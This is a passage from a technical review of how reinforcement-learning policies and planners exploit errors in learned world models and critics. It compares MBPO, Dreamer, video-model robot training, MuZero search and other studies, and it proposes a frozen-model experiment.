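The bound is too loose to use directly. With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards of at most 1 and both errors at 0.01, it allows an overestimate of 598 points, although no return can exceed 100. Most of this comes from the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which reflects errors compounding over a full-length rollout.

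Janner and colleagues' algorithm, model-based policy optimization (MBPO), instead starts each rollout from a state that the agent has really visited and follows the current policy in the model for only $k$ steps. Let $\epsilon'$ be the model's error on the new policy's own behavior. Their bound for these branched rollouts simplifies to

$$2r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{k\,\epsilon'}{1-\gamma}\right].$$

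The first term is the penalty for starting from states the old policy visited, and it shrinks as the rollout gets longer. The second is accumulated model error, which grows. Adding one more step to a rollout of length $k$ lowers the bound as long as $\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi > \epsilon'$. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a policy change of 0.1, the best length is 69 steps for a model error of 0.05 and 11 steps for an error of 0.09. If the error is 0.1 or more, the bound is lowest when the model isn't used.

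The model's error also grows as the policy changes. Janner and colleagues trained a model on data from one policy, continued to train the policy without updating the model, and measured the model's error on each intermediate policy. The error rose with the distance from the original policy, but more slowly when the model had been trained on more data. A longer training run on a fixed model is therefore risky because the optimizer has more time to find errors and the policy reaches states where errors are larger.

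In the experiments on Hopper, a one-legged hopping robot, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 to 15 steps during training. Single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse than short ones, and with 500 steps the model was too inaccurate for the policy to learn effectively.

Janner and colleagues then compared a trained Hopper policy's return in the model with its return in the real environment, and the two agreed closely. Across their tasks, the model tended to underestimate real returns. They conclude that a policy may not exploit the model at all if the rollouts are short enough. But their method also uses an ensemble and picks a member at random for each prediction, so the result can't be credited to short rollouts alone. In robotics, *WISE* (2026) also limits how far its model predicts, and it starts predictions from real situations in which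 the robot is interacting with objects.

### How a critic carries errors past the horizon

A short rollout doesn't limit exploitation if a critic supplies the value of everything that follows. Agents of the Dreamer type usually imagine only a few steps, such as the 15 in *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026). The critic learns from targets of the form

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma c_t\big[(1-\lambda)V(s_{t+1}) + \lambda R_{t+1}\big],$$

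where $V$ is the critic's own estimate, $c_t$ indicates whether the episode continues and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the target gives to later imagined rewards. Because $V$ appears in its own target, an overestimate in one round of training becomes part of what the critic learns in the next. This is called bootstrapping.

Suppose the model overestimates the reward for some behavior by 0.1 at every step, and the discount factor is 0.99. Over 15 imagined steps, the error adds up to 1.4 points. The critic learns from these inflated returns, so its estimate at the end of the next rollout is also too high. If the behavior can continue indefinitely, the critic's overestimate approaches $0.1/(1-0.99) = 10$ points, seven times the error from a single rollout. Training then pushes the actor strongly toward the behavior.

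Real data can counteract this. *R2-Dreamer* (2026) describes how DreamerV3 trains its actor only on imagined trajectories but trains its critic on recorded ones as well. The recorded rewards correct the critic in situations the agent has encountered, but they help less with behavior the agent has never tried outside the model.

### When more training makes the policy worse

In *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models*, Li, Park and colleagues (2026) measured what happens as a policy keeps training in a fixed model of the Atari game Boxing. They trained several world models on recorded games and made the opponent act randomly half the time. Each policy started as an imitation of the recorded play, then trained in one of the models with a penalty for drifting from the imitation. The researchers tested the policies in the real game, where a negative return means the opponent landed more punches.

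| World model | What it predicts | Final return in the game (three runs) | Gains as training continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFWM, the paper's own model | A distribution | 77.4 ± 9.3 | Kept growing |
| DreamerV3 | A distribution | 64.5 ± 6.3 | Lasted |
| JEDI | A distribution | 53.9 ± 6.4 | Lasted |
| SMWM | A single next state | 40.8 ± 38.3 | Shrank |
| LeWM | A single next state | −35.2 ± 24.0 | Shrank |

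Policies trained in the two deterministic models improved at first and then lost some or all of that improvement. This fits the Doom results, where a nearly deterministic model produced useless controllers, and it also fits the finding that choosing ensemble members at random helps. But the five models differ in more than randomness, and the results for SMWM vary widely between runs.

Li and colleagues link LeWM's poor result to drift, since its imagined states moved further from the training data over long rollouts than SMWM's did. Drift could make a policy worse even if the policy hadn't learned to exploit the model's errors. Establishing exploitation would also call for evidence that the predicted return rose while the real return fell, as Kurutach and colleagues found on Swimmer. In either case, the penalty for departing from the recorded behavior wasn't enough to preserve the early gains.

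### Robots trained in video models

Since 2025, several groups have trained robot policies inside models that generate video. The policies are usually vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The video model predicts what the camera would see, and a reward model estimates from the predicted video whether the task succeeded.

These video models tend to show success where the real attempt fails. In one example from *MiraBench* (2026), a robot fails to lift a milk carton, but the video model shows it lifting the carton cleanly. *MiraBench* attributes the error to training data that consist mostly of successful attempts. *DreamTrue* (2026) measured this bias on 240 action sequences from four policies, comparing outcomes in the generated videos with outcomes in a simulator. For its baseline models, the fitted relation was

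$$\text{predicted success} = 0.919 \times \text{true success} + 0.087.$$

The learned model overestimates the success rates of weak policies more than those of strong ones. A policy that succeeds 10% of the time appears to succeed 18% of the time in the model, while one that succeeds 90% of the time appears to succeed 91% of the time. *DreamTrue*'s additional training reduced the average error in estimated success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

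These policies weren't trained in the models that evaluated them, so the measurements show the bias before any policy has been optimized to exploit it. The same caution applies to *PlayWorld* (2026), which found a correlation of 0.88 between predicted and real success rates across a range of policies. A model can rank such policies well and still overrate a policy that has been trained for thousands of updates to score highly in it.

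Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, studied policies trained inside the model. They describe grasps that succeed in the model but fail in reality, and warn that reinforcement learning rewards the policy for producing them. They made two main changes to the training procedure. They started some rollouts near the critical moments of a task, such as states where the current policy had failed, so that the model had fewer steps to predict before the outcome. After a first stage of training, they also collected new trajectories with the improved policy and used them to update the model.

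The experiments tested the method on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of manipulation tasks, and on two real robot arms. Each LIBERO policy began with one demonstration per task, and every method that trained the policy further could use 2,500 trajectories per group of tasks. WMPO is an earlier method that trains the policy in a video model without the new method's two changes.

| Further training | LIBERO, all tasks | LIBERO, long tasks | Franka arm | Piper arm |
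|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5% | 13.8% | 51.1% | 15.5% |
| In the benchmark's simulator | 44.6% | 14.6% | – | – |
| In a video model (WMPO) | 50.9% | 13.8% | 64.5% | 18.9% |
| In a video model (WoVR) | 69.5% | 35.8% | 80.0% | 28.9% |

Training in an imperfect model improved the policies overall, and by more than using the same data for direct practice. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also reports gains from training in a video model, of 5–17% on benchmarks and 24–30% on real robots. So exploitation doesn't usually cancel the benefit of training in a model. However, WMPO produced no gain on LIBERO's long tasks, probably because errors have more steps to accumulate. But WoVR also uses a better video model, so its advantage doesn't come only from how it starts rollouts or updates the model.

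A comparison across papers gives some idea of how much updating the model matters. *HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reproduced WoVR without the update, training each policy for 200 steps in a fixed model. The average success rate on three LIBERO task groups was 60.9%, compared with 80.8% in the original experiments. The starting policies were almost equally good, at 48.7% and 49.4% respectively. The two experiments probably differ in other ways, including the amount of training, so the update may account for only part of the 20-point difference. But the direction of the difference agrees with a survey, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), which notes that a fixed simulator fails most often in the states that a changed policy visits.

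Chen and colleagues kept their model fixed and instead lowered the reward for doubtful predictions. A separate network estimates how unreliable a piece of generated video is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the policy receives

$$\hat R = (1 - \alpha H)\,R,$$

where $R$ is the original reward, $H$ is the estimated unreliability and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. This raised the average to 63.7%. The gain is small, and the researchers chose $\alpha$ separately for each group of tasks. On a real robot, the method succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, compared with 29 for WoVR and 27 for the starting policy, which is too few trials to separate the methods.

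Adding failed attempts to the model's training data addresses the bias more directly. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) reports that training on new failures by the policy reduced the model's optimism by 12.4 percentage points. The added failures also lowered the model's scores for actions that succeeded in reality, and the paper cautions that the improved predictions do not show that control improved.

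Exploration can make the problem worse. *WoVR+* (2026), a successor to WoVR, found that very random exploration made some robots' movements jerky and led to more false predictions. Random actions can therefore take a policy further from the data, even though randomness in the model's predictions can protect it.

The published gains also come from models that researchers thought were good enough to train policies in. In the robot-learning project *Dream to Remember* (2026), the researchers judged one of their world models too inaccurate for optimizing a policy and did not train a reward model for it.

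### A policy rewarded for finding errors

In *PROWL*, Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026) trained a policy specifically to look for model errors, whereas the policies above all found them while pursuing a task. The policy plays the real Minecraft game while a 1.3-billion-parameter video model predicts what will appear on screen. The policy's reward rises with the difference between the predicted screen and the actual one. The researchers then train the model on the trajectories it predicted worst and repeat the process.

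The policy starts as a copy of a reference policy that had learned from videos of people playing. During training, it maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{prediction-error score}\big] - c\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\big],$$

where the KL divergence measures how far the policy's action probabilities have moved from the reference policy's, and $c$ sets the penalty for moving away.

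With the weakest penalty, $c = 0.5$, the policy learned to swing the camera around wildly. Late in training, its camera moved about twice as fast as in runs with a stronger penalty. These movements kept the model's prediction error high but taught it little of use. With $c = 1.0$ or $1.5$, the policy stayed closer to normal play. The model's error on the collected trajectories rose at first, as the policy found difficult cases, and then fell as the model learned them. The runs also produced 27 combinations of actions that appeared in neither the human data nor the reference policy's play, none of them from the run with the weakest penalty.

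Güzel and colleagues checked whether the search for errors was worthwhile by giving another copy of the model the same amount of training on games played by the unchanged reference policy. On trajectories from other runs, the error was 0.826 for the original model, 0.727 for the comparison model and 0.685 for the model trained with $c = 1.5$. So about 70% of the improvement came from the additional training on ordinary play. They ran each setting only once, so some of the differences between penalties could be due to chance.

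The experiment shows how readily a trained policy finds model errors when it is rewarded for finding them, but not how often a policy trained on an ordinary task would. The reward counts errors in every direction, including overly pessimistic predictions, which an ordinary task would not reward a policy for finding. The result for the penalty probably carries over to ordinary tasks, because staying near familiar behavior keeps any policy closer to the model's training data. The penalty cannot help where the model makes errors about the familiar behavior itself.

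### Why a planner has to use the same model

Without a planner for comparison, it is hard to tell whether a policy fails because of its training or because of the model. At a temperature of 0.10, the Doom model contains no fireballs, so a planner using it would also have had no reason to dodge. The planner's failure would not show whether searching before each action is riskier than training in advance.

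Li and colleagues also used LeWM for planning with CEM, which succeeded 82.5% of the time on average across four tasks. This result isn't comparable to the return of −35 in Boxing, because the researchers trained a separate LeWM for each task and none of the four planning tasks had an opponent who acted at random.

A comparison like the one suggested for Wall would avoid these problems, especially if it recorded both predicted and real returns at several search budgets. Freezing the model matters because many of these methods retrain it on data that the policy collects. If a planner and a policy each collected their own data, they would soon be using different models, and any difference in how much they exploit model errors could come from the data instead of the optimizer.

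## Comparisons of separate planners and policies

The closest controlled comparison uses critics and no model of motion. Marino and colleagues trained two kinds of agent on simulated robots. One has a policy network that produces its action in a single pass, and the other has a network of the same architecture that refines its action in each state over five steps. Amos calls the refining kind semi-amortized, because the network learns how to optimize during training but still uses the objective when it acts, which a fully amortized network does not. Other studies compare a complete planning agent with a complete policy-based one, but those agents differ in many ways besides when they optimize.

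### One pass or five refinements

Both of Marino and colleagues' agents describe their next action with a Gaussian distribution. Both try to maximize the critic's average estimate for actions drawn from it, plus a bonus for randomness that encourages exploration. The one-pass network maps the state directly to the distribution's parameters $\lambda$, which are a mean and a standard deviation for each action dimension. The refining network starts with every mean at 0 and every standard deviation at 1, then applies the update

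$$\lambda \leftarrow \omega \odot \lambda + (1-\omega)\odot\delta$$

five times. At each step it receives the state, the current $\lambda$ and the gradient of the score with respect to $\lambda$. It outputs new values $\delta$ and weights $\omega$ between 0 and 1, which set how much of the old values to keep ($\odot$ multiplies entry by entry). The gradient indicates which changes would raise the score in this particular state.

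Each agent trains two critics, and its value estimate is the mean of their scores minus $\beta$ times their standard deviation. If the critics score an action at 12 and 8, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 2. The default of $\beta = 1$ gives 8, which is the lower score, and $\beta = 2.5$ gives 5. If both critics score the action at 9, the estimate is 9 at either setting. A larger $\beta$ therefore steers the agent away from actions on which the critics disagree, where their estimates are less reliable.

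At $\beta = 1$, the refining agent's critics overestimated returns more than the one-pass agent's did, and its policy changed faster during training. Raising $\beta$ to 2.5 reduced both effects. Marino and colleagues measured the overestimation by taking 100 states and actions from a random policy and comparing the critics' estimates with the returns the agent obtained from there. This captures error that has already spread through the critic, but it does not quite measure exploitation, which means overestimation of the agent's own choices.

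The error spreads by bootstrapping, and a stronger optimizer feeds it more. Suppose the critic overestimates every action by $B$ on average, and the agent's choice of the next action adds a further overestimate $b$. After an update, the general bias is $\gamma(B+b)$, so it settles where

$$B = \gamma(B+b), \quad\text{or}\quad B = \frac{\gamma\, b}{1-\gamma}.$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, $B$ is 99 times $b$. If nothing else corrects the critic, an optimizer whose choices add 0.02 of bias per step ends up with a general bias of about 2 points, compared with about 1 point for one that adds 0.01. This general bias also inflates the values of actions that the agent would never choose.

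Amos warns about this feedback when discussing the method. According to Amos, a better optimizer can exploit the critic's optimistic errors, so a policy with a higher estimated value may do worse in the real system. Amos adds that fully amortized policies have the same problem if they optimize the critic too hard early in training, but that iterative policies make it worse. The warning explains Marino and colleagues' result but isn't independent evidence for it.

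### Why the refining agent still earned more

The refining agent matched or beat the one-pass agent in real returns on every task, including hopping, walking and running robots, with five runs per task. This is compatible with the refining agent's greater overestimation, partly because the two results come from different settings. For the comparison of returns, the refining agent trained with a larger penalty, $\beta = 2.5$ (1.5 on Hopper), which suppressed some of its extra exploitation. The one-pass agent kept $\beta = 1$ because a larger penalty didn't help it.

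Better data collection probably explains more of the advantage. When an agent exploits a model's error, it collects data that can correct the error, as with the models that Kurutach and colleagues kept retraining. A weaker optimizer may never try the overrated action, which leaves the error in place, and it may also miss good actions. Marino and colleagues conclude that more accurate optimization matters mainly during training. On Half-cheetah, agents that used more refinements throughout training, up to five, generally received more reward.

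Some of the benefit came from more varied exploration. The refining network can reach different good actions in the same state by starting from different initial values, while the one-pass network always outputs one Gaussian. With a more flexible distribution that could have several peaks, the one-pass policy caught up on Hopper and Walker2d (a two-legged walking robot) but not on Half-cheetah. On Walker2d, even an agent that refined its action only once did better than the one-pass agent.

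Each agent also trained its own critics on data it had collected. On Half-cheetah and Walker2d, the critics' architectures differed too, because the researchers used whichever design worked better for each agent. The comparison is therefore between two complete training processes. It shows that the stronger optimizer needed a more pessimistic critic, but it does not show how much each optimizer would overrate its choices if both used the same critic.

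### Optimizing harder only at test time

A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to answering that. Marino and colleagues took trained one-pass agents and ran 50 gradient steps on the network's output before each action. The versions with and without these steps used the same critic, and neither was trained further, so they differed only in how much they optimized at decision time. The extra steps didn't noticeably change real returns.

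They also let refining agents, which had trained with five refinements, make five more. By the critic's estimate, the actions improved further, but real returns stayed about the same or got slightly worse, with small declines on Half-cheetah and Walker2d. Tian and colleagues saw a much larger effect of the same kind when they ran CEM for too long on Wall.

The small effect is unsurprising because the amortization gap was only a small part of the total score, so extra steps had little left to gain. The search also started from the network's chosen action and adjusted it locally, as many agents that plan from their own policy do. Marino and colleagues note that a critic is usually accurate near the current policy. A CEM planner that draws thousands of samples from scratch would search much further away, where the same critic may be far less reliable. The experiment therefore suggests that a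 little extra search does little harm, at least around a well-trained policy.

### Switching to a new value estimate

The refining network follows the gradient of whatever score it receives, so it can work with a score it never trained on. Marino and colleagues tested this on Half-cheetah by training the network in an agent that uses only critics, then moving it to an agent that also uses a learned model. The second agent estimates value by combining two steps of predicted motion with the critics' estimates of what follows. The transferred network immediately matched the performance of the model-based agent.

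The experiment measured real returns, not overestimation, on only one task. It is still relevant to exploitation because a network that responds immediately to a corrected score would presumably respond just as quickly to a score with new errors, whereas a one-pass policy does not respond immediately to either.

### PlaNet and Dreamer

PlaNet and Dreamer look like a natural experiment because the same research group built both. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced PlaNet, which plans with CEM before every action and has no policy network or critic. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) introduced Dreamer, which trains an actor and a critic inside a world model of the same type. On 20 simulated control tasks, Dreamer's average return after 5 million steps was 823, while PlaNet's was 332.

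These scores are real returns, reported without the returns the model predicted, so they measure performance but not how much each agent exploits model errors. Dreamer's critic could also explain the difference, because it estimates rewards beyond the horizon, which PlaNet ignores. The Dreamer paper tested this by varying the horizon for Dreamer, PlaNet and an actor trained without a critic. The critic made Dreamer much less sensitive to horizon length and let it solve tasks with distant rewards. The actor without a critic ignores rewards beyond the horizon, as PlaNet does, so comparing those two at the same horizon is a fairer test of planning against training than comparing the headline scores.

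Dreamer and PlaNet also each collected their own data, so after 5 million steps their models could be quite different even though the architecture was similar.

Hafner and colleagues chose CEM as PlaNet's planner partly because it solved all the tasks they considered when given the true dynamics, so the search itself was good enough on those tasks. PlaNet also starts every search from a fresh Gaussian, which avoids the repeated optimization of a single plan that worried Boney and colleagues. Hafner and colleagues warn that purely deterministic predictions make it easy for a planner to exploit inaccuracies, and they found that the model needed both random and deterministic components. Policies trained in nearly deterministic models of Doom had similar trouble, so this weakness seems to affect both planners and policies.

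Dreamer's actor learns from gradients passed back through the learned model. According to Hafner and colleagues, earlier researchers had commonly avoided such gradients because methods without them are more robust to model errors. Dreamer's high returns show that a policy can train successfully this way when new data keep correcting the model, but not that PlaNet's lower returns came from its planner exploiting model errors.

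### Planning and value learning in grid worlds

Alver and Precup (2022), in *A Look at Value-Based Decision-Time vs. Background Planning Methods Across Different Settings*, tried to compare agents that differ only in how they plan. Each agent learns a value for every action in a state and has no separate policy network. The decision-time agent looks ahead with its model before acting, while the background agent trains its values partly on simulated experience and takes the action with the highest value.

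The first experiments used problems small enough for the agents to store every value in a table. The planner ran 50 simulated episodes to choose an action, and the background agent, Dyna-Q, made 100 simulated updates after each real step. The two performed equally well over 50 runs, including after the goal moved.

Alver and Precup also prove that the two must perform equally once each has a value-equivalent model, meaning one in which any optimal policy is also optimal in the real environment. The proof assumes that both agents find an optimal policy for their model. These assumptions rule out harmful exploitation, because optimizing the model can't lead to a worse policy. The theorem therefore doesn't establish which method would be more vulnerable to a model with serious errors.

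With neural networks, the planner did at least as well as Dyna-Q. Alver and Precup ran both 25 times on each of several grid worlds, where an agent must reach a green square, sometimes while avoiding lava. They also tested the agents on transposed versions of the lava layouts used in training, with lava densities above and below the training density. The planner did significantly better at every density. It could plan for each new layout when it encountered it, whereas Dyna-Q would have needed more experience there to update its values.

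They argue that Dyna-Q does worse because training on experience generated by its early, inaccurate models does lasting damage to its value network. The planner's early models are just as inaccurate, but it updates its value network only with real experience, so a poor prediction affects only the current decision. *Physical AI*, a 2026 survey, similarly notes that planning uses predictions to select immediate actions, while learning in imagination passes prediction errors into the policy and the values.

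Dyna-Q sometimes remained behind even after its model had become value-equivalent, which supports this explanation. But a value-equivalent model can still predict the wrong returns, for example by overestimating every behavior's return by the same amount. That wouldn't change a planner's choices, but a value network trained on a mixture of real and simulated experience would overrate the actions that the simulated experience covered. Dyna-Q's continuing deficit could therefore come from new errors as well as the lasting effects of earlier ones.

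The experiment measures only return, and it changes two things at once, because the planner looks ahead and its value network also learns from cleaner data. Adding a third agent that learns its values from real experience only and acts without looking ahead would help separate the two. If that agent performed as well as the planner, the advantage would come from the data. Alver and Precup also didn't give the agents equal computation. They chose these grid worlds because agents can easily learn value-equivalent models in them, which helps isolate their hypotheses but leaves relatively little model error to exploit.

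### Planning with limited data

In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that scarce data hurt a planner less than trained policies in simple navigation tasks. One might have expected the opposite, because a model learned from less data should have more errors. They compared PLDM, a planner that searches a learned latent model with MPPI, with five kinds of trained policy on 23 datasets. All the agents learned only from fixed recordings without rewards.

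In one environment, the agent must pass through a door to reach a goal in another room. The table gives success rates after training on 3 million recorded steps. In the last column, none of the recorded trips pass through the door.

| Agent | How it acts | Good-quality data | No trips through the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| HILP | Policy that follows directions in a learned space | 100.0% | 100.0% |
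| HIQL | One policy sets subgoals, another reaches them | 96.4% | 26.3% |
| GCIQL | Policy trained with learned values | 93.6% | 22.0% |
| CRL | Policy trained with a learned measure of which goals are reachable | 89.3% | 14.7% |
| GCBC | Policy that imitates recorded actions | 86.0% | 8.4% |
| PLDM | Planner with a learned model | 79.6% | 34.4% |

With plenty of good data, the planner was the weakest of the six agents. Without recordings of the door, its success rate fell to 34.4%, but it still beat four of the five policies. It also made the best use of small datasets, succeeding almost 50% of the time with only a few thousand recorded steps. In a separate environment where the maze changed, only the planner reliably solved unfamiliar layouts, even after training on just five. When Sobal and colleagues trained and tested the agents on a single fixed maze, every agent succeeded at least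 97% of the time, so the policies failed because of the new layouts, not the basic task.

The planner could also change goals without retraining. To make it avoid a pursuing agent, the researchers reversed the sign of its cost, so it maximized the predicted distance from the pursuer. The planner evaded the pursuer better than HILP, the only policy they could adapt to this task.

These results measure only performance. The policies never use the planner's learned model, so they can't exploit its errors. Some of them train on learned values, which also have errors, but the study doesn't compare predicted with actual success for either the planner or the policies. The results do show that exploitation, however common it was, didn't prevent the planner from outperforming most policies when data were limited.

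The planner's 79.6% with good data could reflect exploitation of model errors, an inadequate search or a distance measure that poorly represents progress toward the door. Sobal and colleagues suggest it may also arise because learning to predict motion makes less use of good demonstrations than learning a policy does. The check that Jia and colleagues devised could separate some of these explanations by testing whether the model scores a known successful route above the one the planner chose.

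The planner and the policies also differed in tuning and computation. For the two-room environment, the researchers adjusted the planner's learning rate and loss weights for each dataset but left most of the policies' settings at their defaults. The planner took 13.4 seconds to act through a 200-step episode, about 100 times as long as GCIQL, which took 0.12 seconds. Either difference might partly explain the planner's better results with scarce data.

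### One frozen model, two optimizers

The test suggested for Wall, with both optimizers using one frozen model, would avoid these confounds. It could run as follows.

1. Train a world model on a fixed dataset, then freeze its predictions of motion and reward. If the task needs a critic, train one on the same dataset and freeze that too.
2. Train policies to maximize the model's predicted return, saving copies throughout training. Run a planner on the same predicted return, with the same horizon and action limits, at several search budgets.
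3. Choose new starting states from the distribution used to train the policies. From each state, record the return that the model predicts for each optimizer's behavior and the return that the behavior really earns.
4. Compare the overestimates, both at equal computation and at equal predicted return.

For the planner's choice $\hat a(s)$ and the policy $\pi_\theta$, the central quantity is the difference between their overestimates in the same state,

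$$D(s) = \big[\hat J(s,\hat a(s)) - J(s,\hat a(s))\big] - \big[\hat J(s,\pi_\theta) - J(s,\pi_\theta)\big].$$

A positive average means the planner exploits the model more than the policy does. Using the same states for both reduces noise, because some states are harder to predict than others.

The comparison at equal predicted return is necessary because a weak optimizer exploits few of a model's errors. Suppose a full search finds plans with a predicted return of 10 and an actual return of 8, while the policy has a predicted return of 9 and an actual return of 8.5. The model overestimates the policy's return by 0.5 and the planner's by 2. If the planner's actual return is also 8.5 when researchers stop its search at a predicted return of 9, the difference comes only from how hard each one optimized. If the stopped planner's actual return is 8, the policy does find better behavior at the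 same predicted return.

Matching the computation of a planner and a policy is difficult because most of the policy's computation happens in training, before its first decision. If a planner scores 9,000 sequences per decision and a policy trains on 9 million sequences of the same length, their model use is equal after 1,000 decisions. Over 100 decisions the policy has used the model ten times as much as the planner, and over 10,000 decisions the planner has used it ten times as much as the policy. Researchers should therefore report results for several numbers of decisions. *Physical AI* likewise recommends counting the data, model training and imagined rollouts used when evaluating policies trained in imagination.

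Some optimizers can exert far more pressure on a critic than others in the same number of iterations, so comparing them by iteration count would be misleading. Marino and colleagues compared their refining network with CEM and with Adam, a gradient-based optimizer, on the same critic-based objective. CEM and Adam needed more than ten times as many iterations to reach a comparable score, although the refining network ran only about 15–25% slower.

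The planner and the policy should also have the same access to observations. In a deterministic simulator, researchers could run the policy inside the model, record its actions, and then execute them in the simulator without correction, as they would a single plan. This gives the fairest measure of how much the model overestimates the value of each action sequence. They could then repeat the test with both the planner and the policy observing the real state at every step, which is closer to ordinary use.

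A frozen critic makes the comparison fair, but it also prevents model errors from building up in the critic, which can happen in Dreamer-style agents. A second version of the experiment could let the policy train its own critic in the frozen model. If the overestimates grew much larger than in the first version, the cause would be this buildup of errors, not training the policy in advance.

The world models needed for such a test already exist. Li and colleagues used theirs both for planning and for training an actor, though on different tasks. In language models, researchers can make a similar comparison between best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning on one frozen reward model, though that model doesn't predict motion. Researchers who run the robot version should repeat it with several independently trained models, because one unusual error can dominate the results, as the mislabeled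 positions did on Wall.

Researchers could also test whether policies exploit model errors less because they share behavior across states, which is the usual explanation. They would copy an accurate simulator, add errors of known size to the copy's rewards and use the copy as the model. In one condition, each error would affect a few scattered states. In another, the same kind of error would occur everywhere. If the usual explanation is right, policies should exploit the scattered errors less than a planner does and lose most of that advantage when the errors are widespread. Varying the size of the policy network would then show how much capacity a policy needs to learn the scattered errors one by one.

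## Agents that contain both a policy and a planner

Some agents have a trained policy and a planner that share a learned model and a critic. Researchers can switch the planner off and let the policy act alone without retraining. This is close to the frozen-model test because the weights are identical in both conditions. However, the planner usually starts from the policy's suggestions, so switching it on mostly tests search near the policy. The policy has also often learned from data that the planner collected, and most studies report only real returns, which show whether planning helps but not how much the model overrates each choice.

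### How the policy guides the search

MuZero, an agent that plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, plans with Monte Carlo tree search. Its model predicts future rewards, values and move probabilities instead of images. Each simulation follows a path of imagined actions from the current state, adds one new state to the tree and updates the estimates along the path. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, give the rule for choosing an action at each state $z$ in the tree, which is to maximize

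$$Q(z,a) + c\,\pi_\theta(a\mid z)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1+N(z,a)}.$$

Here $Q$ is the estimated return of action $a$, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried an action, and $c$ is about 1.25. The policy network supplies the probability $\pi_\theta(a\mid z)$, known as the policy prior.

After 49 visits from the current state, an untried action with a prior of 50% gets a bonus of 4.4, while one with a prior of 1% gets only 0.09, so the search may never try it. If that action is still untried after 624 visits, its bonus is 0.32. A larger budget therefore lets the search try more actions that the policy rates as unlikely, as well as look further ahead. After the search, MuZero samples its move according to the visit counts, so one inflated estimate can't determine the move unless later simulations keep returning to that action.

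TD-MPC2, an agent for robot control, ties its search to the policy much more loosely. It plans three steps ahead with MPPI and uses its critic to estimate the return after that. According to *TD-MPC2* (2023), some candidate sequences come from running the policy in the model, and the search starts from the previous plan shifted by one step. With the default settings listed in *Dream-MPC*, only 24 of the 512 sequences in each round come from the policy. The planner has no penalty for choosing actions that the policy would never take.

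An earlier version of the agent limited the search differently, by planning only one step ahead at the start of training and gradually lengthening the horizon. *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2022) describes this as a way to keep the errors of an untrained model from dominating the plans.

### What search adds to a trained MuZero

In 2020, Hamrick and colleagues tested MuZero on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, Go on a small board and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They scored each agent on a scale where a random policy gets 0% and full MuZero gets 100%. Agents that searched during training but acted from the policy alone at test time had a median score of 90.3%, while agents that never looked more than one step ahead scored 46.7%. Most of the benefit of planning therefore remained when agents acted from the policy alone, though search at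 test time was still crucial for Go and for Acrobot, a two-link pendulum that the agent must swing upright.

They also varied the search budget of fully trained agents on every task except Go. With their usual budgets, mostly 50 simulations per move, the agents scored 7.4 percentage points higher than without search. With 625 simulations, they scored a median of 4.7 points below their usual level. When the researchers replaced the learned model with the true simulator, larger budgets raised scores about 2 points above the usual level. This suggests that model errors caused much of the loss, although the study doesn't compare predicted with actual returns. The effect also varied by task, with more search slightly raising scores on Acrobot and Sokoban but lowering them on Minipacman, a simplified maze game.

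Deep search was often unnecessary during training too. Search trees limited to two steps produced reasonably strong policies even in Sokoban and Go. In Minipacman mazes unlike those used in training, search at test time improved performance slightly up to 125 simulations, but more simulations reduced it sharply. When search used the true simulator instead of the learned model, performance began to fall only at 3,125 simulations. An accurate model delays the decline but doesn't prevent it, because the critic and the policy prior still contain errors.

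The worst failure came when Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action regardless of its prior and picks the one with the highest value. Performance collapsed at every search budget, even with the true simulator. In Sokoban, which has five actions, the agent already did much worse than the policy alone after five expansions, enough to try each action once. The researchers attribute this to the critic, which tends to have larger errors for actions the policy rarely takes.

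Choosing the highest of five scores can't cause so much damage by itself. With five equally good candidates and independent normal errors, the average overestimate is only about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the errors. The errors for unfamiliar actions must therefore be large.

### Where MuZero's model is accurate

He et al. measured how these errors depend on the policy. They trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole, 30 on a deterministic Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They listed every possible action sequence of a fixed length (eight steps for Cart Pole, four for the other two) from states the agents had reached, and compared each sequence's predicted return with its real one. The error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to take, in all three environments and throughout training. Even for the agent's own behavior, the error grew with the number of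 predicted steps.

The model is also unreliable for evaluating policies better than the agent's current one. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models saved early in training made large errors when evaluating the policies that the same agents learned later. A planner using such a model could miss an improvement because the model underestimates its value. These measurements use absolute errors, so they don't distinguish such underestimates from the overestimates that a planner exploits.

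To test how much the policy prior protects the planner, He and colleagues replaced the prior with a uniform one, which favors no action. They also replaced the critic with random rollouts in the model so that the critic's errors couldn't affect the result. Planning with the learned model and a uniform prior failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout and did poorly in Cart Pole. With MuZero's own prior, planning improved on the policy in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander but not in Breakout.

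A good prior also saves search time, which would help even with a perfect model. But in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, the prior made a bigger difference with the learned model than with the true one, and extra simulations didn't quickly make up for its absence. In Cart Pole, the researchers confirmed that the prior kept the search on trajectories with smaller prediction errors. The policy prior therefore seems to protect MuZero from its model's errors as well as speed up the search.

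### Switching TD-MPC2's planner off

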